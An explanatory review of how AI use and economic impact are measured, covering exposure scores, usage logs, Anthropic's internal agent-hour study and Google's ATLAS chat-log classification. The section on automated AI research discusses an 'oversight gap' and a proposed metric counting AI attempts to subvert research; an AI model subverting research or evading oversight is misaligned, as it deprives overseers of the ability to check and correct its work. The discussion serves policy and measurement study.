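# Research agendas for measuring how AI systems are used and what they do in the world

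## Use, capability and impact: what there is to measure

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reached hundreds of millions of people within three years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Developers test these models at length before release, but it is harder to find out who uses them afterwards, for which work, how much of that work people hand over, and whether anyone ends up better or worse off. Since 2023, AI companies, government institutes, economists, evaluation researchers and research funders have published research agendas, which are lists of the questions in this area that they most want answered.

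The questions of how much AI can do, how many people use it and what it is doing to jobs are easy to confuse because the answers all tend to be percentages.

### From capability to impact

There are six stages between what an AI system can do and its effect on society. The first is capability, which is what the system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The second is access, which depends on price, language, an internet connection and often an employer's permission. Adoption means that a person or firm uses AI at all, by some stated threshold, such as once in the past week. Use covers what people do with the system, how often, and how much of the task they hand over. Researchers call it automation when someone gives the task to the AI, and augmentation when the two work on it together. Use may then affect the individual, for example by saving an hour or causing a skill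 to fade. The last stage is the effect on society, on employment, wages, prices or inequality, after individuals and their employers have reacted to one another.

Impact covers the last two links. It is the difference AI makes to an outcome, compared with what would have happened without AI. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so a measure of impact needs a stand-in for it, such as a control group or a similar firm that did not adopt AI. A count of users needs no stand-in and is much easier to produce.

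Much of the argument about jobs rests on a measure from the capability end of the chain: exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could in principle perform or speed up. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, took some 19,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what workers in each occupation do. For each they asked whether access to a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half, with no loss of quality. Human raters and the model GPT-4 supplied the answers. In the version that later work mostly uses, a task scores 1 if the model alone would be enough, 0.5 if it would take further software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is a weighted average,

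E = Σ wᵢβᵢ,

where βᵢ is the score of task i and wᵢ its weight in the job. So an exposure of 0.5 can describe a job in which AI could speed up half the work and not touch the rest. It can equally describe a job in which every single task is waiting for software that nobody has built.

By this method, around 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% could have at least half affected. Eloundou and colleagues did not forecast adoption, and they warned that technical feasibility does not guarantee higher productivity or automation. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) complain in *AI Exposure Scores* that people who quote the numbers have not always repeated this warning. They also cite a replication in which three newer models applied the same rubric and produced average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6.

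The half point for missing software greatly affects the results. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) recalculated the 2023 ratings with other values. The number of American workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5 is 5.5 million if tasks that need such software get no credit, and 74.1 million if they get full credit. No data can show which figure is right, because the choice is how far to count software that doesn't exist yet as if it did.

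Even a perfect exposure score would not measure use or impact. In March 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compared the 2023 exposure ratings with its own usage data. Under the ratings, 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations was feasible for a language model, while observed Claude use covered 33%. Part of the gap arises because Anthropic gives only half weight to work done jointly with Claude and has no data on rival products, but part of it surely reflects feasible work for which people don't use AI. Anthropic gives the example of authorising drug refills, a task with the top exposure score for which it found no Claude use. Legal constraints, software requirements and the need for a human check can all keep people from using AI for a feasible task.

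Measuring use also doesn't show whether the user gains. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a random selection of the tasks. Alex Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of such studies, reports that the programmers were 19% slower with AI but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The sample was small and the tools have improved enormously since, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to the present, but the finding that the programmers misjudged AI's effect on their speed is more durable.

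The best-documented gap between use and economic impact is in Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people to use them, 93% of workers had used one at work, 28% did so daily, and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Humlum and Vestergaard then compared adopters with non-adopters before and after chatbots arrived. They found no effect on average earnings or hours, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out effects above 2%. Most users (85%) reported spending the time they saved on other job tasks.

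The same records show that young workers' employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as it had in the United States, but the firms that had adopted AI did not drive the fall. An analyst who had only exposure scores might well have blamed AI. This evidence is limited because the records stop in December 2024, before AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) were in wide use, and because comparing adopters with non-adopters misses any effect that is the same for both.

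### Five kinds of evidence

Usage logs are a company's records of conversations or requests, which researchers study in de-identified form. They provide an enormous number of records of what people did, rather than what they remember doing. But they cover only the company's own platform, so Claude's logs omit a lawyer who works in a specialised legal product, as well as anyone who uses no AI. They also don't show what happens after the user copies the text out, such as whether a legal brief was any good. Mouchel and colleagues found Claude use for only 7.6% of the tasks they could match to Anthropic's data. When no use is recorded for a task, it may mean that AI is no help, that people have been slow to try it, or that they do the work elsewhere. The measure also depends on exposure ratings, because Anthropic counts a task only if the 2023 ratings judged it feasible. A task that scored 0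 is therefore never counted as used, however often people use Claude for it.

Surveys reach non-users and cover every product at once. With a proper sample they can describe a whole country, and in Denmark, linking them to official records made them far more valuable. But they depend on what respondents know and how they understand the question. Goldschlag points out in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that some people use AI inside other software without realising it. The estimates he collects for the share of businesses using AI in 2025 run from 9% to 78%, in large part because sources differ in what they count as AI and as use. Respondents can also misjudge how much time AI saves them, as METR's programmers did.

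A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. It is quick to repeat and lets researchers compare models, and developers can run it before release, when there are no users to observe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists reasons why the scores often fail to predict performance in practice. A model may have trained on the test questions, or it may write code that works but needs hours of human repair to its documentation and formatting before a real project can use it. Benchmarks also cover different kinds of work unevenly. A 2025 survey of 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which Imas summarises, found that legal work, about 70% of it digital, made up 0.3% of what they test. Scores also miss some effects entirely. Models of similar capability can treat their users quite differently, which is why *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026)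 calls capability "a poor proxy for human impact".

Experiments are the most direct way to learn what difference AI makes, because they assign access to it at random. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without AI, while a field experiment randomises access during ordinary work or life. The results can depend on the details of the tool. In a trial with 206 law students, described in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), AI that highlighted passages in legal complaints cut the time for the task by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries of the same documents improved neither speed nor quality. Such a trial covers one task, one tool and a short period, often with participants who have just received instructions. It doesn't show whether a law firm would save the same 30%, or what the firm would do with the time. Schmidt Sciences'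 *Advancing quantitative social science research*, a funder's call for proposals, says there are still too few high-quality field experiments in workplaces.

Incident reports describe particular cases in which an AI system did harm or came close to it, such as a court filing that cites judgments a chatbot invented. They come from companies, regulators, journalists and the people affected. A single report can establish that a problem occurs, which matters most for rare and serious harms that an average would hide. It cannot give a rate, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unnoticed or how many millions of uses passed without trouble. A rise in reports may reflect more harm, more use or more attention.

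### One occupation, five figures

An imaginary country has 100,000 paralegals, the assistants who prepare documents and research for lawyers. Five research teams measure AI's place in the occupation, and each does so correctly.

| What the team measured | Finding | What it suggests by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.80, all from tasks that score 1 | Most of the job is open to AI |
| Adoption | 60% used AI at work in the past week | AI has already arrived |
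| Share of tasks done with AI | 15% of users' work | AI is still marginal |
| Time saved in a trial | 30% on document review | Firms could manage with far fewer people |
| Employment | Up 1% in two years, to 101,000 | Nothing much has happened |

Someone starting from exposure might estimate that AI could at least halve the time for 80% of the work, and so free 40% of all paralegal hours, the equivalent of 40,000 jobs. Using the trial's 30% saving instead of half lowers the figure to 24% (0.80 × 0.30). The two estimates are compatible because exposure is a judgement about what AI could do, while the trial tested one tool with particular users. In practice, six in ten paralegals use AI, for 15% of their work. If they save 30% of the time on that work, the saving is 0.60 × 0.15 × 0.30, or 2.7% of the occupation's hours, the equivalent of 2,700 jobs. It may be less, since the trial tested document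 review and many of the paralegals using AI may be drafting emails.

The 1% growth in employment doesn't show whether AI created or eliminated paralegal jobs. Suppose all the saved time goes into more casework, so that 101,000 paralegals do work that would have taken about 103,800 without AI. If clients would have brought that work anyway, AI has eliminated about 2,800 jobs that were never advertised. If clients brought it only because faster review made lawyers cheaper, and employment would otherwise have stayed at 100,000, AI has created 1,000 jobs. To tell which happened, a researcher needs an estimate of employment without AI, perhaps from similar firms that held off adopting it.

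Real paralegals present a similar puzzle. Their exposure is 0.53 on the 2023 measure and 0.86 on the calibrated index that Mouchel and colleagues built in 2026. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* counted 376,200 jobs in 2024 and projected only 600 more by 2034. The bureau's earlier projection, for 2023 to 2033, was 1.2% growth. The explanation in *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* was that AI can sift and summarise documents, so lawyers and paralegals will spend less time on review. This argument goes from what AI can do to its effect on employment and assumes the steps in between. The bureau has since classified occupations by AI exposure, combining three theoretical measures with two based on observed use.

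### What a research agenda does

No instrument covers everything there is to measure, so organisations have to choose, and they publish their choices in research agendas. These agendas affect how staff time, grants and access to data are allocated. Staff at a company or institute work on the questions their employer has listed, and grant applicants shape their proposals to fit the funder's call. Because the logs belong to the companies, outsiders who want to study them need a question the company is willing to support. For example, the call that OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, issued in June for its Economic Research Exchange offers a grant of $25,000, a further $7,500 a month for an assistant, and access to approved usage data, but never to conversations. Researchers keep control of design and analysis, but publication goes through a review process agreed with OpenAI.

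*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 list of technical questions, noted in passing that someone should study how to predict and respond to the economic and social consequences of machine learning. OpenAI took this up in March 2022, nine months before ChatGPT. *A Research Agenda for Assessing the Economic Impacts of Code Generation Models* (Manning, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) set out what OpenAI wanted to learn from Codex, a model that wrote computer code and solved 28.8% of the problems in its main test.

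Their agenda named three direct impacts (productivity, employment and skill development) and three indirect ones (competition between firms, consumer prices and inequality). They separated the two groups because they expected that research on indirect impacts would often need results from research on direct ones. The findings were meant to inform decisions about when and how to release a model, how to design the next one, and what governments should do. In the accompanying call for outside researchers, OpenAI (2022) argued that developers should support independent work on these questions "rather than exclusively conducting research in-house". OpenAI gave priority to projects that were unlikely to happen without its help and to those that outsiders were better placed to lead.

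The 2022 Codex agenda included a request for better datasets that map job tasks to model capabilities. A year later Eloundou, Manning and Mishkin, who had co-written it, published the exposure scores with a fourth colleague. In July 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a twelve-month collaboration between its chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and two outside economists, Jason Furman and Michael Strain, to develop a new agenda and new metrics for AI's effect on jobs. The 2026 call also covers households, schools, small businesses and public services, and its first question is how researchers can "move beyond AI exposure" to measure which occupations are actually changing. The 2025 and 2026 agendas from OpenAI and many other organizations have replaced the 2022 agenda.

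## The Anthropic Institute's questions, and how far AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic wrote its agenda mainly for its own staff at the Anthropic Institute, whereas OpenAI addressed its 2026 call to outside researchers. The Institute, led by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, brings together three of the company's research teams, which stress-test Claude for dangerous capabilities, study how people use it, and track its effect on jobs and the economy. At the launch, Anthropic emphasized the Institute's "access to information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess".

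*Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 7 May 2026, lists dozens of questions under four headings: economic diffusion, threats and resilience, AI systems in the wild, and AI-driven research and development. Many of the questions call for measurement. Others call for forecasts or for decisions about who should have which powers, and data can inform these but not settle them.

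### The four areas

Among its questions on economic diffusion, Anthropic asks how concentrated AI usage is across firms. It could already answer this for its own customers by calculating what share of business traffic comes from the largest 1%. But if a firm buys from three developers, each developer's records show only part of its usage, so a figure for the whole economy would require developers to pool their records. Anthropic also asks whether concentrated adoption changes profit margins and workers' share of income. Answering that would require company accounts and a comparison with similar firms that adopted later. Anthropic will contribute more detailed and more frequent data from the Anthropic Economic Index, its ongoing series on Claude usage.

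A harder question is how people will become experts if AI takes over the routine work that paralegals and junior analysts learn from. Researchers could follow trainees in offices that handed this work to AI and in offices that didn't, then test both groups on difficult cases without AI. But the results would come at about the same time as any shortage of experts. Data on junior hiring would be available sooner, though they would show only how many people get the chance to learn.

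Anthropic also asks whether AI companies could control how fast AI spreads in each sector by adjusting "dials", as a central bank adjusts interest rates. Price is one such dial, and a company could vary it at random to measure how usage responds. Whether anyone should slow the spread of AI in accounting to protect accountants is a political question.

On threats and resilience, the central question is whether AI structurally favours attackers over defenders. After someone publishes a software flaw, cybersecurity researchers can measure how long it takes for a working attack to appear and how long it takes for most affected computers to get the fix. If AI shortens the first interval more than the second, attackers are gaining. These measurements describe the current balance, but calling an advantage structural also means predicting that it will last. Biological attacks are too rare to measure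 this way, so the evidence has to come from uplift studies and similar tests.

Anthropic also asks whether it can build tools that show when people use AI for surveillance or repression. It could test such a tool by planting known cases in its usage logs and counting how many the tool finds, although this wouldn't reveal anything about people who use other companies' models. Its question about a crisis hotline, like the one between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War, is about designing an institution, so little can be measured until someone builds a hotline or rehearses its use.

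The third area, AI systems in the wild, covers what happens to people and institutions that deal with AI. One question is whether people start to write and think alike when much of a population consults the same few models. Researchers could collect essays from schools that gained access to AI at different dates and check whether the essays become less varied after each school gains access. The staggered dates would help them distinguish a chatbot's influence from a passing fashion in prose. To find out whether deference to AI weakens critical thinking, they could give one group an assistant that makes occasional planted mistakes, count how many the users catch, and retest everyone without AI some months later. Usage logs can't replace this experiment because they contain no unaided work.

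Another question in this area is how far Claude's "constitution", the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, influences the model after release. The developer has a much bigger advantage here, because Anthropic can train two models that differ only in whether the document was part of their training and compare their answers to the same requests. An outsider can record which values the finished model expresses but can't tell where they came from.

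Anthropic's recent work on real use has concentrated on agents. In one study, it analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The researchers wanted to know, among other things, whether people with no formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. The sample averages fewer than two sessions per person over seven months, while users of the tool average 20 hours a week with it. This is enough to compare what different people delegate, but studying dependence would take a long series of sessions from the same people. Because the sample includes only interactive sessions, it also leaves out agents that run on a schedule with nobody present, which is where autonomy is greatest.

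The last area is AI-driven research and development, especially the use of AI systems to develop their successors. Anthropic asks how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster. A drill would show, for example, how many hours pass before a company's leaders notice and what they decide. It could not answer another of Anthropic's questions, which is whether companies or governments should hold the power to slow such an explosion. In May, Clark told Axios, for *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that there was at least a 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Checking such a forecast in the meantime requires measurements, so Anthropic also asks, in a question it calls "telemetry", how to measure the overall speed of AI research and which measures would give early warning.

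### Measuring the speed of research

Agent hours, the time that AI agents spend working, are the easiest measure to collect because the software logs them. They measure effort, so an agent that works all night on an approach that fails adds as many hours as one that works all night and discovers a better way to train models.

Code per person is closer to measuring a product. Anthropic relied on this measure in *When AI builds itself*, its June account of how far it has delegated AI development to AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. But code is an ingredient of research. When code takes less effort to write, people use more of it, for example for charts and test tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

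The time from idea to result is the most important measure and the hardest to take. It is rarely clear when an idea began, projects differ from one another, and the average leaves out abandoned projects. A laboratory could avoid some of these problems by giving researchers a standard task, such as reproducing a known finding, and randomly choosing which of them may use AI.

The gap between these measures follows from a formula that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up only part of a project, the rest of the project limits the gain:

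speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k),

where s is the share of the original time that goes on the accelerated work and k is the factor by which AI accelerates it.

Suppose a research project takes 100 working days: 10 to choose the idea, 40 to write the code, 30 to run experiments, and 20 to analyse and interpret the results. If AI makes the coding five times faster, s is 0.4 and k is 5.

| What changes | Length of project | Speed-up |
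|---|---|---|
| Coding becomes 5 times faster | 68 days | 1.47 |
| The same, with 10 extra days to check the AI's code | 78 days | 1.28 |
| Coding becomes instantaneous | 60 days | 1.67 |
| Coding and analysis both become 5 times faster | 52 days | 1.92 |

Even if coding took no time, this project would be less than twice as fast. Extending AI to a second stage speeds up the project more than perfecting AI in the first, and ten days of checking offset nearly a third of the 32 days saved.

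The share s in the formula must describe the period before AI sped up the work. Once AI is in use, coding takes only 8 of the project's 68 days, or 12%, and using that figure for s would give a speed-up of 1.1. A company that only now starts tracking its researchers' time may never recover the earlier share.

The eightfold rise in code can't stand in for k, how much faster a single step has become, either, because code per quarter also depends on everything else engineers do in the quarter. If Anthropic isn't getting eight times the results, its engineers are using more code for each result than before.

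The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another in a single project. But a researcher with five agents can run five projects at once, so the laboratory finishes more projects even if each takes as long as before. Eventually the laboratory runs short of computing power for the experiments, or of people to judge them.

### What Anthropic found in its own offices

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 16 October 2026, is the most detailed account so far of AI use inside an AI company. It reports that by August the hours of interactive AI agents outnumbered those of employees by 6 to 1. The study drew on personnel records, AI usage logs, staff surveys, calendars, message patterns, interviewers' score sheets and interviews with 17 employees. Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, summarises the study at length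 in Korean, including how it measured these hours.

The 6-to-1 ratio depends heavily on definitions. Wilmers and colleagues counted only sessions that an employee had started, but they added up the hours of every subagent (a helper that an agent launches for part of a task), so ten subagents working for an hour counted as ten hours. For humans, they multiplied headcount by 40 hours a week. If staff work 60 hours, the ratio falls to 4 to 1. In the research departments alone, the ratio was 19 to 1.

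Wilmers and colleagues found that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a human, according to *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Park says they excluded pauses of more than 30 minutes from agent hours, but shorter pauses may still count. If they do, and waiting also makes up 80% of agent hours, six agent hours contain a little over one hour of activity.

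The evidence on output is better. Commits (saved batches of code changes) per engineer rose to 5.1 times their December 2025 level. But the company roughly tripled in size within a year and newer models kept arriving, so a simple before-and-after comparison is weak evidence. Wilmers and colleagues therefore compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who had not. They dated adoption to the first month with at least five agent sessions, and compared each engineer's output with the same person's earlier output and with colleagues' output in the same month. These comparisons control for lasting differences between people and for anything that affected the whole company at once. Adopters' code output rose substantially.

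Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that the adoption dates were not randomly assigned. An engineer about to start a large programming project has a good reason to begin using agents that month, and would have produced more code even without them.

They also checked whether the extra code was worse. Colleagues deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code when the comparison was limited to the same person's work in the same month and the same part of the codebase. This is some evidence that the code wasn't worse, but engineers may give agents the easier pieces, and people find fewer faults in code that they haven't read closely.

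Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long, at 250 words a minute, employees would need to read everything their agents produce. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists the results per person for one week of agent use: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. A week has only 168 hours, so most of the output in engineering and research goes unread by humans, although no one needs to read every line an agent writes.

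This is what Wilmers and colleagues mean when they call human attention the bottleneck. In the formula, attention belongs to the part that AI hasn't accelerated, and managing agents adds to that part. The share of Claude sessions that employees devote to managing agents, which the company calls "meta-work", rose from 10% to 22%. These figures come from an automatic classifier applied to 2,000 one-line chat summaries, so they don't measure the share of the working day spent on meta-work. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company had grown. Hochstein, a software engineer, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. This is a fair objection, because an idle agent is a loss only if somebody wanted its work sooner.

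The study supplies good data on research effort and intermediate products. But the main measures Park lists don't include the time from idea to result or the share of research time that coding took before agents arrived. A reader can't use them to calculate whether Anthropic's research now runs at 1.5 times its old speed or at 5 times.

### One unusual firm as a leading indicator

Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a "leading indicator" of how AI will change work across the economy. The finding that attracted the most attention was about junior staff, whose share of new hires in technical departments fell from 27% to 9% between March 2025 and June 2026. Their share of technical headcount fell from 21% to 14% over the same period.

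These figures are shares, and the company was growing very fast. If the technical departments tripled along with the rest of Anthropic, the number of junior technical staff doubled even as their share fell from 21% to 14%. Anthropic's hiring preferences did change, though. In an April survey, about a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said they had cut hiring because of AI. A firm with stable headcount that made the same change would have far fewer places for beginners, and we can't learn from Anthropic's experience how that would turn out.

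In the study, heavy use of AI went together with less junior hiring only in programming and research, which is a reason not to generalise too quickly. Agents also spread through Anthropic's non-technical departments, where sales staff closed more deals and lawyers processed more contracts, but the junior share there hardly moved, at about a quarter of both hires and staff. Those departments may simply be behind, or software may be unusual because tests can check much of it automatically and its junior tasks come in well-defined pieces.

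Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Working with AI* (2026), published in November, reports on 66 interviews that Anthropic's economists conducted with people at 58 businesses that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, which fits the pattern at Anthropic. They all came from Anthropic's customers, though, so the sample probably includes few businesses that had tried AI and given up. In July, Peter McCrory, a co-author of both studies, summarised 18 months of Anthropic's economic research. Fortune (2026) quotes his conclusion that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", at least so far.

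McCrory's finding is consistent with the idea of a leading indicator, which is supposed to move before the economy does. But this makes the idea hard to test, because as long as the economy hasn't followed, one can always say that it will. To be testable, the claim needs a date and a group of firms. For example, if Anthropic is a leading indicator and not a special case, the junior share of hiring at other software companies should drop within a year of their reaching the level of agent use that Anthropic had in early 2026.

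Anthropic may not be typical of other companies. Many of its employees build the tool they are using, its revenue is growing fast, and one employee described an "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything. Anthropic also sells the product whose effects it is measuring. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing, a few weeks before the company's expected stock market listing. These researchers can't repeat the analysis because Anthropic published aggregate figures without the underlying data. The study is good evidence of what can happen in a rich, fast-growing software company, but a weak forecast for insurers or hospitals.

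### Which numbers companies should disclose

Everything known about agent hours at Anthropic comes from what the company chose to publish, using its own definitions and timing. Several groups want more regular disclosure. In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed requiring firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out how the US government should deal with AI developers.

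ARI's broader blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), had already described how this would work. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their AI research, using metrics that an auditor can check, and on how humans oversee it. They would report any material change within four business days. The government would publish only an annual summary for the industry, but could order an examination if a filing gave it reason to.

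The duty would apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It would cover models that a company uses only internally, which matters because a developer can use a model to help build its successor long before any customer sees it. ARI argues for quarterly filings on the grounds that automated research could make AI advance too fast for any fixed schedule for revising safety standards.

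The fullest list of candidate metrics came earlier, in March, when *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14. The paper covers more than speed, and its central concept is the oversight gap, the difference between how much human oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to check and leaving fewer people who understand it. It can also narrow the gap by freeing researchers' time and providing better monitoring tools. The table lists six of the metrics and the main weakness of each.

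| Metric | What it would show | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Existing tests mostly cover software engineering |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | How fast AI is progressing | Doesn't separate AI's contribution from people's |
| Researchers' time, by activity | Where human attention goes, including oversight | Requires tracking employees |
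| Computing as a share of research spending | A shift from staff to machines | Also rises when chips become dearer |
| Defects in AI-produced work, by level of review | Whether errors get past people | Arrives after the damage |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | How much oversight AI needs | Counts only the attempts that someone detects |

The second row comes closest to measuring the outcome of research. If a model this year needs half the computing power that last year's model needed to reach the same score, efficiency has doubled, regardless of whether people or AI systems found the improvements.

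Chan and colleagues also urge companies to measure safety research and capabilities research separately. Doubling the speed of both might be harmless, but if only capabilities research sped up, safety would fall further behind each year. They worry this could happen because progress in safety is harder to measure, which makes it harder to automate. The easiest way to compare the two would be to ask staff on each team how much AI helps them. But staff can misjudge this, as METR's programmers did, so companies would also need some timed experiments to check the survey answers.

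They think governments should build systems for confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry totals. They suggest the reports could include AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts at subversion, and how companies divide their computing power. Confidentiality addresses the commercial objection that a breakdown of computing power would show rivals what a company is working on. But outside researchers, who are best placed to question the definitions, would see very little.

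Definitions are a serious weakness of metrics like agent hours. Anthropic's count includes only sessions that employees start themselves, so a company that moved the same work to agents running on a schedule would report fewer agent hours while automating more. Any required metric would need a common definition, which the regulator would have to revise about as often as companies change the way they work.

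Nobody knows what values of these metrics should cause alarm, either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that Chan and colleagues' metrics come with no threshold for excessive automation, and that the defect counts are lagging indicators. A ratio of 19 agent hours to one human hour in a research department might be dangerous or ordinary. The paper proposes making development wait, under a condition agreed in advance, for evidence that the responsible people understand what they are building.

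Demand for such a trigger has grown inside the companies. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which makes 23 policy recommendations of its own. To set a pace, a government would first need to measure how fast the research is moving. Quarterly filings could begin to provide that measurement, and a few years of them might show which numbers change before something goes wrong, if the research moves slowly enough to allow that much time.

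## Google's ATLAS and other studies of chat logs

In their study of Anthropic's staff, Wilmers and colleagues could check the usage logs against personnel records and interviews. For most other people who use AI, researchers have only the logs, which don't record a person's occupation or why they asked a question. AI companies therefore have a language model read the conversations and infer the missing facts.

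Google's Activity, Task, Landscape, and Adoption Study (ATLAS) pools more interactions than any study before it. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analyses 14,653,926 interactions with three products built on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. The products are the Gemini app, a chatbot; AI Mode, a conversational form of Google Search; and the Gemini API, which programmers use to send requests to the model from their own software.

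### From a conversation to a percentage

One of the team's examples of an ambiguous request is a user asking for help with the tax implications of a contract. Following this request through the procedure is useful because errors are possible at almost every step.

Google sampled about five million interactions per product from 6 to 19 April 2026, leaving out requests of fewer than ten tokens (words or pieces of words) and those that the model didn't answer. It later weighted the results by each product's real traffic in each country, because with equal samples the API would make up a third of the total. US tax returns were due on 15 April, so Iscenko and colleagues warn that accountants may look more prominent than usual. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that tax questions in the US were about eight times as common at the deadline as on an average day in May.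 Each API request also counts the same as a whole conversation, though a program may send many requests to finish one job.

Software then removed contact details, financial records, government identifiers and health information, and replaced account identifiers with random ones. This protects users but can also remove clues about what a request was for. The data also exclude attached files, so if a user uploaded a contract, the classifier labels the request without it.

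Gemini then used the redacted text to classify whether the request was part of someone's job. Job hunting, academic study and general self-improvement didn't count. The contract question could have come from an accountant or from someone selling a flat. If Gemini misclassified a conversation, it went into the wrong one of two pipelines, and no later step corrected the error.

In the work pipeline, Gemini summarized the professional task in each conversation in a sentence or two, and Google discarded the full text. A Google DeepMind tool called OCTO converted each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouped similar summaries into clusters. Gemini described each cluster from a sample of its members. It then assigned an occupation and task to each cluster instead of each conversation, so every conversation in a cluster has the same labels, even if it doesn't belong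 there. To protect privacy, Google deleted every cluster with fewer than ten users, so unusual work was the most likely to be removed. This left 550,407 clusters.

Gemini assigned each work cluster to one of 34 broad families of occupations, then to an occupation within the family, then to one of that occupation's tasks in O\*NET. If it chose the wrong family, it could not then choose the right task. It also had to choose a task even for work in Lagos or Jakarta that O\*NET, an American catalogue, doesn't describe. Gemini might assign the contract question to lawyers, accountants or business operations specialists. It assigned non-work clusters to one of 456 activities from the American Time Use Survey, for which a sample of Americans record everything they do in 24 hours. Google then added up the weighted conversations in each category, again dropping any category with fewer than ten users.

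The approach comes from Clio, a system that Anthropic described in 2024 and uses for its Economic Index. Clio also uses a language model to summarise conversations and label clusters of summaries, so that analysts needn't read the originals. One of the changes in Google's version is that it gives Gemini the possible categories in random order, because language models tend to favour options in certain positions.

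### How often the classifiers are right

To test its labels, Google had Gemini write 18,801 artificial conversations, each based on a known task or activity, because real conversations don't come with correct labels. Some were fragments, and others included typos, rambling meeting notes or pasted spreadsheets. The classifier separated work from non-work correctly 94% of the time. The procedure put 72% of work clusters in the right one of 23 major occupational groups, 42% in the right occupation and 23% in the right task. With 18,797 tasks to choose from, 23% is far better than chance, but most task labels were still wrong.

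The labels did much better with three human raters, who reviewed 120 real work clusters and judged 86% of the task labels reasonable, meaning that the label either fitted or was close enough not to distort the economic interpretation. Part of the gap arises because O\*NET's tasks overlap, so a label can differ from the official answer and still be sensible. Iscenko and colleagues think the raters also accepted plausible labels that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. The artificial test is biased too, because Gemini both wrote the conversations and classified them.

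Even 94% accuracy is less reassuring than it sounds when one category is rare. The test used equal numbers of work and non-work conversations, but in the app and AI Mode only 13.5% of conversations came out as work. Suppose the classifier errs equally often in both directions. Then it labels 6.3% of non-work conversations as work, and because there are so many of them, these errors outnumber the work conversations that it misses. The true share of work would be about 8.2%:

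0.937 × 0.082 + 0.063 × 0.918 ≈ 0.135.

If all the errors were missed work, the true share would be about 15%. Iscenko and colleagues give only the overall accuracy, so either is possible.

### Broad use, by a low bar

Iscenko and colleagues' main finding is that AI use at work is spread across most occupations but limited to a minority of tasks in a typical one. They observed it in 68% of occupations, which employ 88% of American workers, but in only 21% of a typical occupation's tasks.

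An occupation counts toward the 68% if at least 50 users worldwide did some of its work with Gemini during the sample period. Fifty electricians anywhere in the world are enough for the 88% to include every electrician in America, so that figure does not measure how many workers use AI.

A task counts if at least 25 users did it. An occupation with 19 tasks, four of which count, scores 4/19, or 21%. The score would be the same whether the other 15 tasks had 24 users each or none, and whether the four took up most of the working week or an hour of it. The reported 21% is the median score among occupations with at least one task that counts. The other 29% of occupations have none, and including them would lower the median. Google has no data on what share of their tasks individual workers do with AI, so the figure doesn't support Axios's report that "the average worker" uses AI for 21% of tasks.

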